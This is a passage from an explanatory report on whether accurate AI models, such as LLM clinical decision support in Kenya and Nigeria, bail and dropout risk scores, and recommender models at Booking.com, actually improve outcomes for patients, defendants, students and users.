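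Accuracy fell least in models used at the hospital whose records they were trained on, and in models tested soon after deployment. It fell more after long use without retraining and in models that were weak to begin with. These comparisons are rough because the studies differ in their tasks, their measures and the age of their stored data. The evidence on late inputs is stronger because the two London models were run on the same patients on the same days and differed only in their inputs. Teams that run and publish silent tests may be more careful than most, in which case accuracy would usually fall further than these studies show.

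The first Epic Sepsis Model had a far larger loss than any of the medians. The margin by which its AUROC exceeded 0.5 fell by at least half between the company's own test and the independent one. When a model loses that much, a buyer should check the target and timing that the developer chose for the original test before looking for faults in the live data.

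## Does better-looking medical advice improve patients' health?

Software based on large language models can now give health workers written advice about individual patients. Doctors who read the resulting notes usually rate them as better, but researchers have not yet shown that the advice improves patients' health. The fullest evidence comes from AI Consult, a program that checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. In 2025, researchers there studied almost 40,000 visits, mainly through the records, and then ran a randomized trial that followed patients for two weeks.

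The two studies relied on different kinds of evidence. Process measures capture what staff do or write, such as how complete a note is or how often they follow an alert. Patient outcomes are what happens to patients, such as recovering or going to hospital. Process measures are easier to collect, and improvements in them are easier to detect, but Coiera warned that these improvements may not carry over to patients' health.

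### The first version of AI Consult

Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree and treats everything from coughs to high blood pressure. From February 2024, these clinicians could click a button in the electronic record to get a language model's comments on a case. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, a 2026 study of this version, found that clinicians used the tool in 47% of visits. Some skipped it because they felt confident about the case.

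In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 of these consultations. The physicians judged that 99% of the responses agreed with local guidelines, but the clinicians had changed their notes in only 38% of cases. The response included potentially harmful advice in 115 cases (7.8%), and clinicians had fully or partly adopted it in 67 of those (58%). Follow-up reviews found no patient whom this advice had harmed. Still, clinicians adopted harmful advice at a higher rate than they changed their notes overall, so there was little sign that they were screening it out.

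### The 2025 study

Penda introduced a second version in January 2025. It runs whenever a clinician moves from one part of the record to the next. A green mark means no problem, and a yellow bell offers optional advice. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge, though they can still ignore the advice.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) evaluated this version in 15 clinics from late January to mid-April. The research team came mostly from Penda and OpenAI. OpenAI makes the underlying model, GPT-4o, and paid for the study. Penda randomly chose half the clinicians in each clinic to have the tool. For the other half, the tool ran without showing its alerts, so the team could see which ones those clinicians would have received.

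A panel of 108 physicians then rated 5,666 visit records without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

The raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. As they did not know who had the tool, this should have added noise without favouring either group. A more serious concern is that they saw only the notes. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Errors of history-taking fell the most, by 32%, but a clinician who asked about allergies and didn't write down the answer could have been marked as making one. The tool may therefore have improved the notes more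 than the care. When GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, was used to rate the records instead, its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors. Korom and colleagues suggest that ratings by language models may show larger gains because a language model had also checked the notes as clinicians wrote them.

The tool had no clear effect on patients. Penda phoned them eight days after the visit to ask whether they felt better. Among those who answered, 3.8% of the patients whose clinicians had the tool did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. Unplanned return visits and visits to other clinics were about equally common in the two groups.

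Whether patients go elsewhere for care is also a doubtful measure of quality. Of the patients who the raters thought had received inappropriate drugs, 7.9% sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. An antibiotic does nothing for a viral cold, but it may satisfy a patient who expected one. If AI Consult prevented such prescriptions, more patients might go elsewhere, which would make the tool look worse on this measure even though care had improved.

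### The randomized trial

Four days after that study ended, a separate team that included some Penda staff began a trial designed to measure patient outcomes, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The team randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research.

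Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit and lost touch with only about 1% of them. A panel of six family physicians then decided which of the reported events were treatment failures. Failures included return visits with unresolved symptoms, a need for unplanned hospital or emergency care, and adverse events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Neither the callers nor the panel knew which patients' clinicians had the tool.

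Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The odds ratio is the odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) with the tool, divided by the odds without it. These counts give a ratio of 1.08, slightly worse with the tool. After the team adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the tool.

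News reports could therefore give opposite impressions of the same trial. NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) gave only the raw percentages, while Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease in failures. Both said the difference was not statistically significant.

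The raw and adjusted results can favor different groups if the two groups saw their patients at different clinics, for example when one clinic's patients are sicker than the other's.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) |
| Both | 99 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

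The tool reduces failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with the tool because it was used mostly at clinic A. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion.

The real trial had a similar imbalance. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. Because of this imbalance, 0.77 is a better estimate than 1.08, although it is based on only 196 failures, about two per clinician. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics also favoured the tool, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

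The confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that this amounts to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. If the tool reduced the odds by 23%, a trial with this much uncertainty would produce a statistically significant result only about a third of the time. They write in their summary that the tool "did not reduce treatment failure", but the results support only the weaker conclusion that the trial did not detect a reduction.

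Even a small benefit could be worth paying for. The language model cost about four cents per patient, or $40 per 1,000 patients. If it prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, each would cost about $8 to prevent, not counting the cost of building the tool and training staff. Spending on antibiotics was also about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, which is more than the model cost. But the team had not planned this analysis, so the saving needs confirmation.

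### Better notes, similar treatment

The panel also rated 2,000 of the trial's consultations from the records. With AI Consult, the odds of a higher rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for the completeness of the note. Chance is very unlikely to explain these differences.

The decisions the team counted hardly changed. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients with the tool and 79% without it. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults checked when they had the tool and 5.5% when they did not, and the tool did not clearly increase the share who then started treatment. Some of these comparisons were small, with only 315 patients in the one on antibiotics, so they could have missed a moderate improvement. But they are little evidence that better plans on paper led to better treatment.

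Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians fully followed it in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28% of cases.

The 2025 study suggests that coaching can change this. At first, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as clinicians who could not see the alerts. Penda then appointed enthusiastic staff as coaches, told clinicians how they compared with their colleagues, and asked them to write notes during the visit instead of afterwards. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors also grew, from 4% in the first month to 13%. However,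 the margins of error overlap and Penda had improved the software in the meantime, so coaching may not explain all of the increase.

### Two care plans for each patient in Nigeria

The Kenyan raters and panel worked from records and follow-up reports, without having examined the patients. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used physicians who had examined the patients themselves. The study covered 660 visits to two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker with a three-year diploma questioned each patient, wrote a care plan, received comments from a language model and then revised the plan. Each patient therefore had one plan written without the advice and one written with it.

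The patient then saw an on-site physician, who started afresh and provided the actual treatment. The physician read the health worker's two plans, labelled A and B, only after treating the patient, and judged what harm each would have done. The team compared the plans in four ways.

| How the team judged the plans | Without the advice | Change with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| On-site physicians' ratings, 450 patients | 64% contained an error | 0.9 points lower, not significant |
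| Match with the physician's own plan, 660 patients | 66% lacked a drug the physician prescribed | 1.4 points lower, borderline |
| Laboratory tests for three illnesses | 7.4% of treatment decisions were wrong | 0.4 points lower, not significant |
| Academic physicians' ratings, 59 patients | 63% contained an error | 16 points lower, significant |

The physicians' ratings cover fewer patients because the team excluded those made early on, when a software error always showed the physicians the unassisted plan first.

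For about half the patients, the on-site physicians judged the two plans equally harmful. When they saw a difference, they preferred the assisted plan only slightly more often than the other. Their ratings are consistent with anything from about 4 percentage points fewer plans with errors to 2 points more. That range includes a small improvement, but not one as large as the 7-point fall in treatment errors in the Kenyan records. Plans with very severe expected harm were about one percentage point less common with assistance, though the evidence for this is weak. The physicians could sometimes guess which plan was the assisted one, and tended to rate it more favourably when they did, so prejudice against AI probably doesn't explain the result.

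The laboratory results were mixed. The team tested patients with relevant symptoms for malaria, urinary infections and anemia, including many whom nobody had planned to test. After reading the advice, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more negative tests for the other two conditions. Of the 27 anemia tests they added, one found anemia. When the model advised one health worker to treat only after a positive malaria test, the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

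The academic physicians, who only read the notes, saw a much larger improvement. Their 59 patients were not typical, because the team had chosen cases where the on-site physicians saw serious harm in the unassisted plan or a large difference between the unassisted and assisted plans. But the on-site physicians' ratings of the same patients showed no significant improvement. Abaluck and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to patients with high blood pressure, for whom the academics valued the extra treatment more than the on-site physicians did.

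The academics may have been right, since they had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better. But the on-site physicians may have known that a patient had come in for a different problem or was unlikely to keep taking the pills. The study can't separate the effect of examining patients from the effect of training. It does show that whether a tool appears to work can depend on who judges its advice.

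### What a record leaves out

Suppose a woman tells a health worker that she has a cough. The health worker does not ask how long she has had it, writes "cough, no fever" and plans to treat a cold. The language model suggests adding advice on fluids and when to return. A reviewer comparing the two plans later will probably prefer the revised one because it is more complete and fits the symptoms in the note. A physician who asks how long the cough has lasted learns that it has been two months, orders a test for tuberculosis, and judges both plans wrong because they treat a cold and omit the test.

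The model and the reviewer work from the same note, so both miss what it leaves out. Abaluck and colleagues criticize record-based reviews for this reason, saying that such reviews mainly test whether a record is consistent with itself. The problem also arose in the 2025 study at Penda, where staff filed 12 safety reports about patients who had been harmed or might have been. In three of these cases, the tool could not have helped because the clinician never entered the necessary details or the patient left early.

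A program can still flag a blank field or a suspicious number. A Penda clinician told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. The tool could flag his fast heart rate because someone had measured and recorded it, and it advised her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

Abaluck and colleagues tested how much of the problem came from missing information. They kept each health worker's plan but replaced the accompanying description of the patient with the physician's, then asked the model for new advice. Its advice on laboratory tests moved closer to the physician's decisions, but its advice on drugs changed little. The model still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's. Missing information therefore seems to explain only part of the gap, although the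 physicians' notes may have been incomplete too.

This also complicates the comparison between the two groups of judges in Nigeria. The academics had the health worker's plans, the on-site physician's notes and the test results, so they could see some of what the health worker had missed. They did not know about anything the physician had noticed but not written down.

### How well health workers filtered the advice

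Developers often defend imperfect advice by saying that a trained person makes the final decision. This safeguard works only if that person accepts good suggestions more often than bad ones. The Nigerian team used GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, to judge whether each suggestion would bring a plan closer to the physician's or take it further away, and whether the health worker had followed it.

The model made about 3.8 suggestions per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have taken it further away and the rest had no clear effect. Health workers followed 34% of all suggestions. They accepted about 37% of those that brought the plan closer and 34% of those that took it further away, so their judgement did little to separate good advice from bad. They did best with general advice to patients, where 75% of the suggestions they followed brought the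 plan closer, compared with only 43% for laboratory tests.

The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, and some suggestions that departed from it may have been good. But health workers failed to recognize the problem. They reported an error by the model in only 0.5% of visits and said the model had helped them give better care in 95%. At Penda, every clinician who had the tool and answered the survey said it improved the quality of care. Such surveys show that staff like a tool and may keep using it, but they are poor evidence that patients benefit.

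### Why patients' health may not change

The Kenyan trial could not settle the question mainly because bad outcomes were rare. Bilal Mateen, one of its senior authors, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The rarity of bad outcomes explains the wide margin of error, but it is not evidence of a benefit that the trial missed.

Many of the patients would have recovered whatever the clinician did. Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, said in NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's announcement that many common conditions in primary care go away on their own, so better reasoning may change outcomes only slightly. The 2025 figures support this. Physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of the rated visits without the tool, but only 4.3% of the patients reached by phone eight days later did not feel better. Most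 of these errors either did no harm that patients could feel within a week or were not really errors, so preventing them could not have improved short-term recovery much.

Some benefits might appear only later. Untreated high blood pressure seldom causes a stroke within two weeks, and unnecessary antibiotics do much of their damage by breeding resistant bacteria. A longer trial could detect such benefits, but only if the tool changed treatment. The Kenyan trial found no increase in blood pressure diagnoses and no clear change in how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics for fever, so the two-week follow-up is probably not the whole explanation.

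Unused advice is a more plausible explanation in Kenya than in Nigeria. The Kenyan panel approved of most red alerts, so persuading clinicians to act on them might help more patients. In Nigeria, a health worker who followed every suggestion would have made many changes that the physician had not made. The two results are not directly comparable, because the Kenyan panel judged only serious alerts and did so from the record.

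The control group may also have already gained some of the tool's benefit. Penda had offered the first version in all its clinics, and half the clinicians in the 2025 study had just used the second for up to 11 weeks. They had learned from it, as the share of their visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. Some of them were probably in the trial's control group, where they would still have remembered, for example, to check a child's breathing without the alerts. Agweyu and colleagues add that Penda's regular audits and feedback left less room for improvement than in many other clinics.

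The trial tested GPT-4o, which is far weaker than the models available in late 2026, so its result does not establish how they would perform. A stronger model would probably give better advice, and clinicians might trust it more. But many of the illnesses it advised on would still pass by themselves, and it would miss anything the clinician had not asked about unless it could question patients directly. It would also have to give its advice quickly, because when Penda tried giving the advice as patients left for the pharmacy or laboratory, clinicians had often already explained the plan and were reluctant to change it.

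## Do accurate risk scores change outcomes in schools and courts?

American judges use risk scores to decide whom to release before trial, and schools use them to decide which students to help. Analysis of stored data suggested that an algorithm could greatly improve bail decisions. In real courts, scores have changed judges' decisions a little, but they had no measurable effect on crime or missed court dates in the one randomized trial. Wisconsin's school scores ranked students well, but their effect on graduation is uncertain. The clearest benefit came in a child protection trial, where social workers used a score without following it closely.

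### A simulated gain in New York

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the person can go home, must first deposit money (cash bail), or must wait in jail for trial. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used the records of about 758,000 defendants in New York City. They trained a model to predict who would miss a court date, the only risk that New York judges were supposed to consider. Then they calculated what would have happened if the courts had jailed the defendants with the highest predicted risk.

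With the same number of people in jail, "crime" (here mainly missing court) would have fallen by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. The team had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, because the records had no data on this.

The simulation also assumes that the algorithm's ranking decides who goes to jail, whereas a real judge could ignore the score. The figures therefore estimate the gain if judges always followed the ranking, not the gain a court should expect from buying the software. Judges do seem able to predict misconduct better than they do now. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports a later estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in these predictions.

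### What judges did with the scores

Kentucky made a risk score mandatory at bail hearings in 2011. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose. These results fell short of the New York simulation, in which fewer people were jailed with no increase in crime.

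Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compared Kentucky with Virginia, which used scores in sentencing. The tools recommended less incarceration, but judges barely changed their overall practice and differed widely in how often they followed the advice. In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) found similarly little lasting change in a large Texas county that introduced risk assessment overnight. Release without a money deposit rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted more than two months.

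Comparisons of this kind can include the effects of other changes that happened at the same time. Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided this problem with a randomized trial, which *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, describes as the first of its kind in the field. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court officials received scores from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment in a randomly chosen half of first hearings. The tool is much simpler than the New York algorithm and uses nine facts, such as age and past convictions, to rate the risks that a person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns these ratings into a recommendation of cash bail or a "signature bond", which lets the person leave without paying.

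*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 1,891 cases from the trial's interim data. The judge made the same choice as the tool in 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation (659 of 943) and in 76% after seeing it (716 of 948). Seeing the recommendation did not clearly change the judge's error rate. An error meant requiring bail from someone who would have behaved without it, or releasing someone on a signature who then misbehaved.

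Nobody can see how a person given bail would have behaved without it, but randomly assigning cases to be decided with or without the score lets researchers compare how often people receive unnecessary bail. The two groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave if released on a signature. If the judge releases five fewer of these people per 1,000 on a signature when the score is available, then five more must have received bail they did not need.

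The tool would probably have done worse on its own. Its recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions and would have led to more unnecessary bail. For violent crime, Ben-Michael and colleagues found the judge preferable to the tool unless an unnecessary bail decision is considered less than about a third as bad as a wrongful release.

Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that officials moved towards the recommendations when they had the risk score, but outcomes did not improve. Among people rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 45% got a signature bond when officials had the score, compared with 58% when they did not. Across all cases, 28% of those where officials had the score involved a new crime before the case ended, compared with 27% of those where they did not. Missed court dates, days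 in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

Griffin and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The score may have ranked people poorly, since those with high scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. Bail itself may also have had little effect. The team estimates that bail could change the behavior of only about 5% of the people arrested, and that the other 95% would have behaved the same way whatever the official decided.

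A rough calculation shows how much the second explanation matters. Agreement with the tool rose by 5.6 percentage points, or 56 decisions per 1,000. If bail changes the behavior of 5% of people, those 56 decisions would change the behavior of about three. If the judge had followed every recommendation, about 300 decisions per 1,000 would have changed, but only about 15 people would have behaved differently, some of them for the worse. New York's simulation did not have this weakness because it modeled the decision to jail people, which physically keeps them from skipping court.

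### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. Every year, it used more than 40 facts about each middle school student, including test scores, family income and the size of the school, to predict whether the student would finish high school on time. It labeled students as low, moderate or high risk, and about 11% were high risk. School counselors mostly used the labels to sort students entering ninth grade.

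*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions for about 215,000 eighth graders with whether they graduated on time. Nearly 97% of the low-risk group did, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and under 70% of the high-risk group. The AUROC was 0.80, lower than the 0.86 estimated in earlier work on the system but still high enough to sort students usefully.

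The scores were less reliable as probabilities. They understated students' chances of graduating, more so for White students. In groups where 80% of students graduated, the score was about 0.35 for White students and about 0.60 for non-White students. A school that helped students in order of predicted risk would therefore have reached White students before non-White classmates who were just as likely to graduate.

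Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels helped students by comparing those just below and just above the cutoff between high and moderate risk, a method called a regression discontinuity design. The system added a margin of about 0.03 to each student's predicted chance of graduating and applied the high-risk label if the total was below 0.785. A student with a prediction of 0.754 was labeled high risk, while one with 0.756 was labeled moderate risk. Two such students should be practically identical apart from the label. If students just below the cutoff graduate more often than the general trend would suggest, the help prompted by the label is the likely cause.

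The team fitted a line on each side of the cutoff, using 1,888 students within 0.01 of it, and measured the gap between the lines at the cutoff. The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.0 to 11.6. The study could reliably detect only effects of about 10 points or more. Even a 5-point effect would be surprisingly large for a label, since that is about the difference in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles.

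The estimate also applies only to students near the cutoff, not to those at greatest risk. It compares high-risk students with moderate-risk ones, so if schools gave both groups the same help, the estimate would be zero even if the help worked.

### Why the school was nearly enough

Wisconsin's school districts are heavily segregated by income, so a student's school and district already predict much of the risk of dropping out. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues trained one model on all the data, including data on individual students, and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores and local income. Among the 11% of test students that each model ranked as most at risk, 61% of those chosen with individual data graduated on time, compared with 68% of those chosen without it.

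The individual data identified a needier group, but Perdomo and colleagues argue that the difference hardly matters for targeting help. If a program raises each student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, giving it to 1,000 students from either group produces 50 more graduates.

This argument depends on the kind of help. Suppose instead that a program prevents one in eight failures to graduate on time. The first group has 390 such failures per 1,000 students and the second has 320, so the program would produce about 49 extra on-time graduates per 1,000 students in the first group and 40 in the second. Individual scores would then have some value. But students in the second group had better attendance and test scores, and may have responded better to help because they were closer to graduating. Nobody measured the effects of the help that schools gave, so we don't know which assumption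 is right.

Targeting whole schools also misses struggling students in good ones. But it makes other remedies possible, such as smaller classes. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that targeting schools was "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

### A score that helped

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, report a more encouraging result from a randomized trial with 4,681 cases at a county child protection agency. Every weekday morning, teams of about five social workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They had only minutes for each family and sent an investigator in about 30% of cases. For randomly selected families, the team could also open a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. Teams used the score in at least 73% of those decisions, though they could disregard it.

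Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the agency investigated no more families than before. Investigations shifted towards children who were being harmed and away from children in better health. Surprisingly, children with high scores were not investigated more often. The teams' notes suggest that, with the score, they didn't have to search through a family's history and had more time to discuss what had recently changed at home.

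That explanation is an inference from the notes, and the trial covered only one county. A trial of a similar tool at another agency was disrupted by Covid-19 and was too small to show effects on children. But the main result is strong evidence because hospital admissions do not depend on how social workers write up their cases.

### Four conditions for an effect

A score can improve an outcome only if it gives the decision-maker new information, the decision-maker acts on it, an effective action exists, and there is enough capacity to take it. The cases met these conditions to very different degrees.

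| Case | New information | Acted on | Effective action | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York simulation | Yes, on stored data | Assumed | Jail, assumed to work | Same jail population |
| Kentucky bail | Unclear | Slightly, then less | Release directly reduces jailing | No extra jail space needed |
| Dane County bail | Little | Modestly | Bail affects about 5% of people | No sign of a shortage |
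| Wisconsin schools | Some, but school data gave most of it | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Child protection | Yes, by condensing family records | Yes, indirectly | Investigation | Same number of investigations |

The information has to be new to the person making the decision at the time they make it. The child protection score was calculated from records that the social workers could already open, but they had only a few minutes per family and could not read every record. A school counselor who has known a student for two years may learn much less from a score, even if the score is more accurate.

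Expanding a program can matter more than improving its predictions. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) compares the benefits of the two and concludes that prediction is not always the most important part. Based on Wisconsin's figures, a tutoring program that fills 20 places at random from the high-risk group would reach about eight future dropouts using the individual data and six using only the school data. With 40 places and only the school data, it would reach about 13.

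### Is weak use to blame?

Supporters of risk scores can argue that the predictions were accurate but people used them badly, much as many clinicians ignored good alerts. This is plausible in Kentucky, where the tool recommended releasing more people and jailing would have fallen if judges had followed it. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews similar evidence from several courts, where risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

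Albright (2024) used a natural experiment to compare bail judges' decisions with and without explicit recommendations. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that they protected judges from blame if a released defendant committed a violent crime. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large criminal courts and found that they used risk scores strategically, to manage conflicting pressures. If judges worry about blame, a court is more likely to change their decisions by sharing responsibility for them than by improving the model.

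However, if bail affects only one person in 20, better compliance would have done little in Dane County. Compliance also isn't always desirable. Grimon and Mills estimate that forcing social workers to investigate every family above a certain score would probably have given worse results than letting them use their judgment.

Wisconsin is harder to judge. About two-thirds of districts logged in to the system at least once a year, and the estimate of 4.8 points comes only from those districts, so complete neglect of the system does not explain the result. But people who logged in may not have looked at the scores. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state never prescribed what schools should do for students with high-risk scores and did not systematically record what they did.

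Randomized trials of other school warning systems suggest that schools have trouble using them, but that this is not the only problem. Perdomo and colleagues describe a federal trial in 73 schools that slightly reduced chronic absence within a year but had no effect on suspensions or low grade averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) adds that the same trial reduced course failures. The schools had considerable trouble implementing the system, so a longer trial with more support might have achieved more. A second, two-year trial in 41 schools led to similar conclusions.

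Wisconsin could have learned much more by recording which students received tutoring or counseling. If few high-risk students had received either, the state would have had reason to think schools weren't using the scores enough. If most had received help and still graduated no more often, the state would have needed to improve the help rather than the accuracy of the scores.

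## Do offline gains predict gains for users of online services?

Offline gains have predicted online gains well at some companies and hardly at all at others. At Amazon, the best offline metrics picked the better of two search rankings in 97% of clear cases. At Booking.com, improvements in a model's offline score were almost unrelated to the model's effect on the business. The two companies counted different things and compared different kinds of models. Noise can also hide a real relationship.

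An offline metric is a score that developers compute on logged data or test tasks, and an online outcome is the effect they measure on real users. An online service can measure both for the same change. For example, a travel site can score a new hotel ranking on last month's searches, then run an A/B test to measure its effect on bookings. After a few dozen changes, the company can check whether larger offline gains went with larger online ones.

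Hospitals rarely get more than one such pair, because a single trial can take years. In a talk reported by InfoQ (2026), Booking.com engineer Jabez Eliezer Manuel said the company had run about 150,000 A/B tests, with more than 1,000 going on at once. Fewer than a quarter succeeded, so an easier way to identify the successful ones would be very useful.

These tests mostly measure value to the company, and a guest may regret booking a hotel. Booking.com also counts cancellations and customer service requests, which come closer to showing whether guests are better off.

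### Booking.com's 23 comparisons

Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez (2019), in *150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, drew lessons from about 150 models in use at Booking.com. They made 23 comparisons, covering 46 models, each between a model that had already proved its value in an A/B test and a newer one. For each pair, they recorded the relative change in an offline metric and in a business metric such as conversion, the share of visitors who book. The offline metric was AUROC for classification models and mean reciprocal rank for ranking models. Mean reciprocal rank gives 1 point if the right item comes first, 1/2 if second and 1/3 if third.

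Data Science Central's *Surprise*, an article about the paper, gives the correlation between the two changes as −0.1. With 23 comparisons, the 90% confidence interval from the standard formula is about −0.44 to 0.26. This is evidence against a strong positive relationship, but it doesn't rule out a weak one.

The blogger acolyer notes in *150 successful machine learning models* that machine-learning projects tended to bring Booking.com larger returns than its other successful projects. Some of the biggest improvements came from changing the task, for example by learning guests' preferences from the text of reviews instead of from their clicks. Bernardi and colleagues call offline performance "just a health check", and an offline metric is little help in choosing between two such models because they predict different things.

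### Why a better model may not bring more bookings

Bernardi and colleagues offer four explanations. The first is saturation, which means that a model may already bring in nearly all the bookings it can influence. Suppose a ranking puts the hotel a guest will book among the first five results 95% of the time. Raising this to 97% may bring no extra bookings if most of the other guests would have scrolled down and found their hotel anyway.

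A real gain may also be hard to detect because the change affects too few people. Motohashi's slides on the paper, *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (2019), describe a model that is right 80% of the time. Its replacement corrects half the errors but makes new ones in 5% of cases. Accuracy rises to 85%, but the two models differ in only 15% of cases, so 85,000 of every 100,000 visitors would see the same page with either. Booking.com therefore limits such tests to visitors for whom the models disagree. As models improve and agree more often, this group shrinks and a real gain becomes harder to detect.

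In other cases, developers optimize a proxy instead of the goal itself. One Booking.com model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a visitor was viewing. Visitors clicked more, presumably to compare the hotels, but having so many choices made them less likely to book. Airbnb had a related problem in an A/B test that used a model trained on home-page clicks to choose cover photos for search results. *OptiCover* (2026) concludes from the test that more engagement does not necessarily bring more bookings.

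Finally, accurate predictions can make people uncomfortable. Booking.com saw signs of this with a model that recommended destinations. A couple who have told nobody they plan to visit Porto, for example, may not like seeing it at the top of the page.

Saturation or a small affected group would leave a company with no visible gain, while a bad proxy or uneasy visitors can cause a loss. If a better model doesn't increase bookings, the team can therefore narrow down the cause by checking whether bookings stayed flat or fell. If bookings fell while clicks rose, the likely cause is a bad proxy.

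Offline metrics usually ignore speed as well. Booking.com tested the effect of speed by slowing its service. According to acolyer's account, increasing waiting time by about 30% lowered conversion by about 0.5%. A new model that caused the same delay would have to raise conversion by about 0.5% to offset the delay's effect. The company can measure the effect of the delay separately by running the model for some visitors without using its output, and comparing them with visitors for whom the model does not run.

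### Learning from past releases

Schultzberg (2026), of Spotify, asks in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* what a company needs to know before releasing a change without an A/B test. The paper concerns products built on large language models, whose developers often check an offline score against human ratings. Schultzberg argues that a release decision should depend on whether changes in the score have predicted changes in the online outcome across earlier releases of the same kind, instead of on agreement with human raters.

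The paper's example is a customer support chatbot. Offline, another language model grades its replies. Online, the company counts the customers whose problem is solved without a human agent or a second contact within seven days. Suppose the grader agrees with people about nearly every reply, and two releases each raise the share of passing replies by two percentage points. One improves answers about refunds, which customers request every day, and the other answers about a product few people own. The offline gains are equal, but the refund release solves many more problems.

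Agreement about individual users isn't enough to predict online gains either. Schultzberg constructs a case in which the offline measure fully explains the effect on users within every release, yet the size of the offline gain gives no information about whether the next release will help or harm them. This can happen because the link between the measure and the outcome differs between releases.

### How noise hides a relationship

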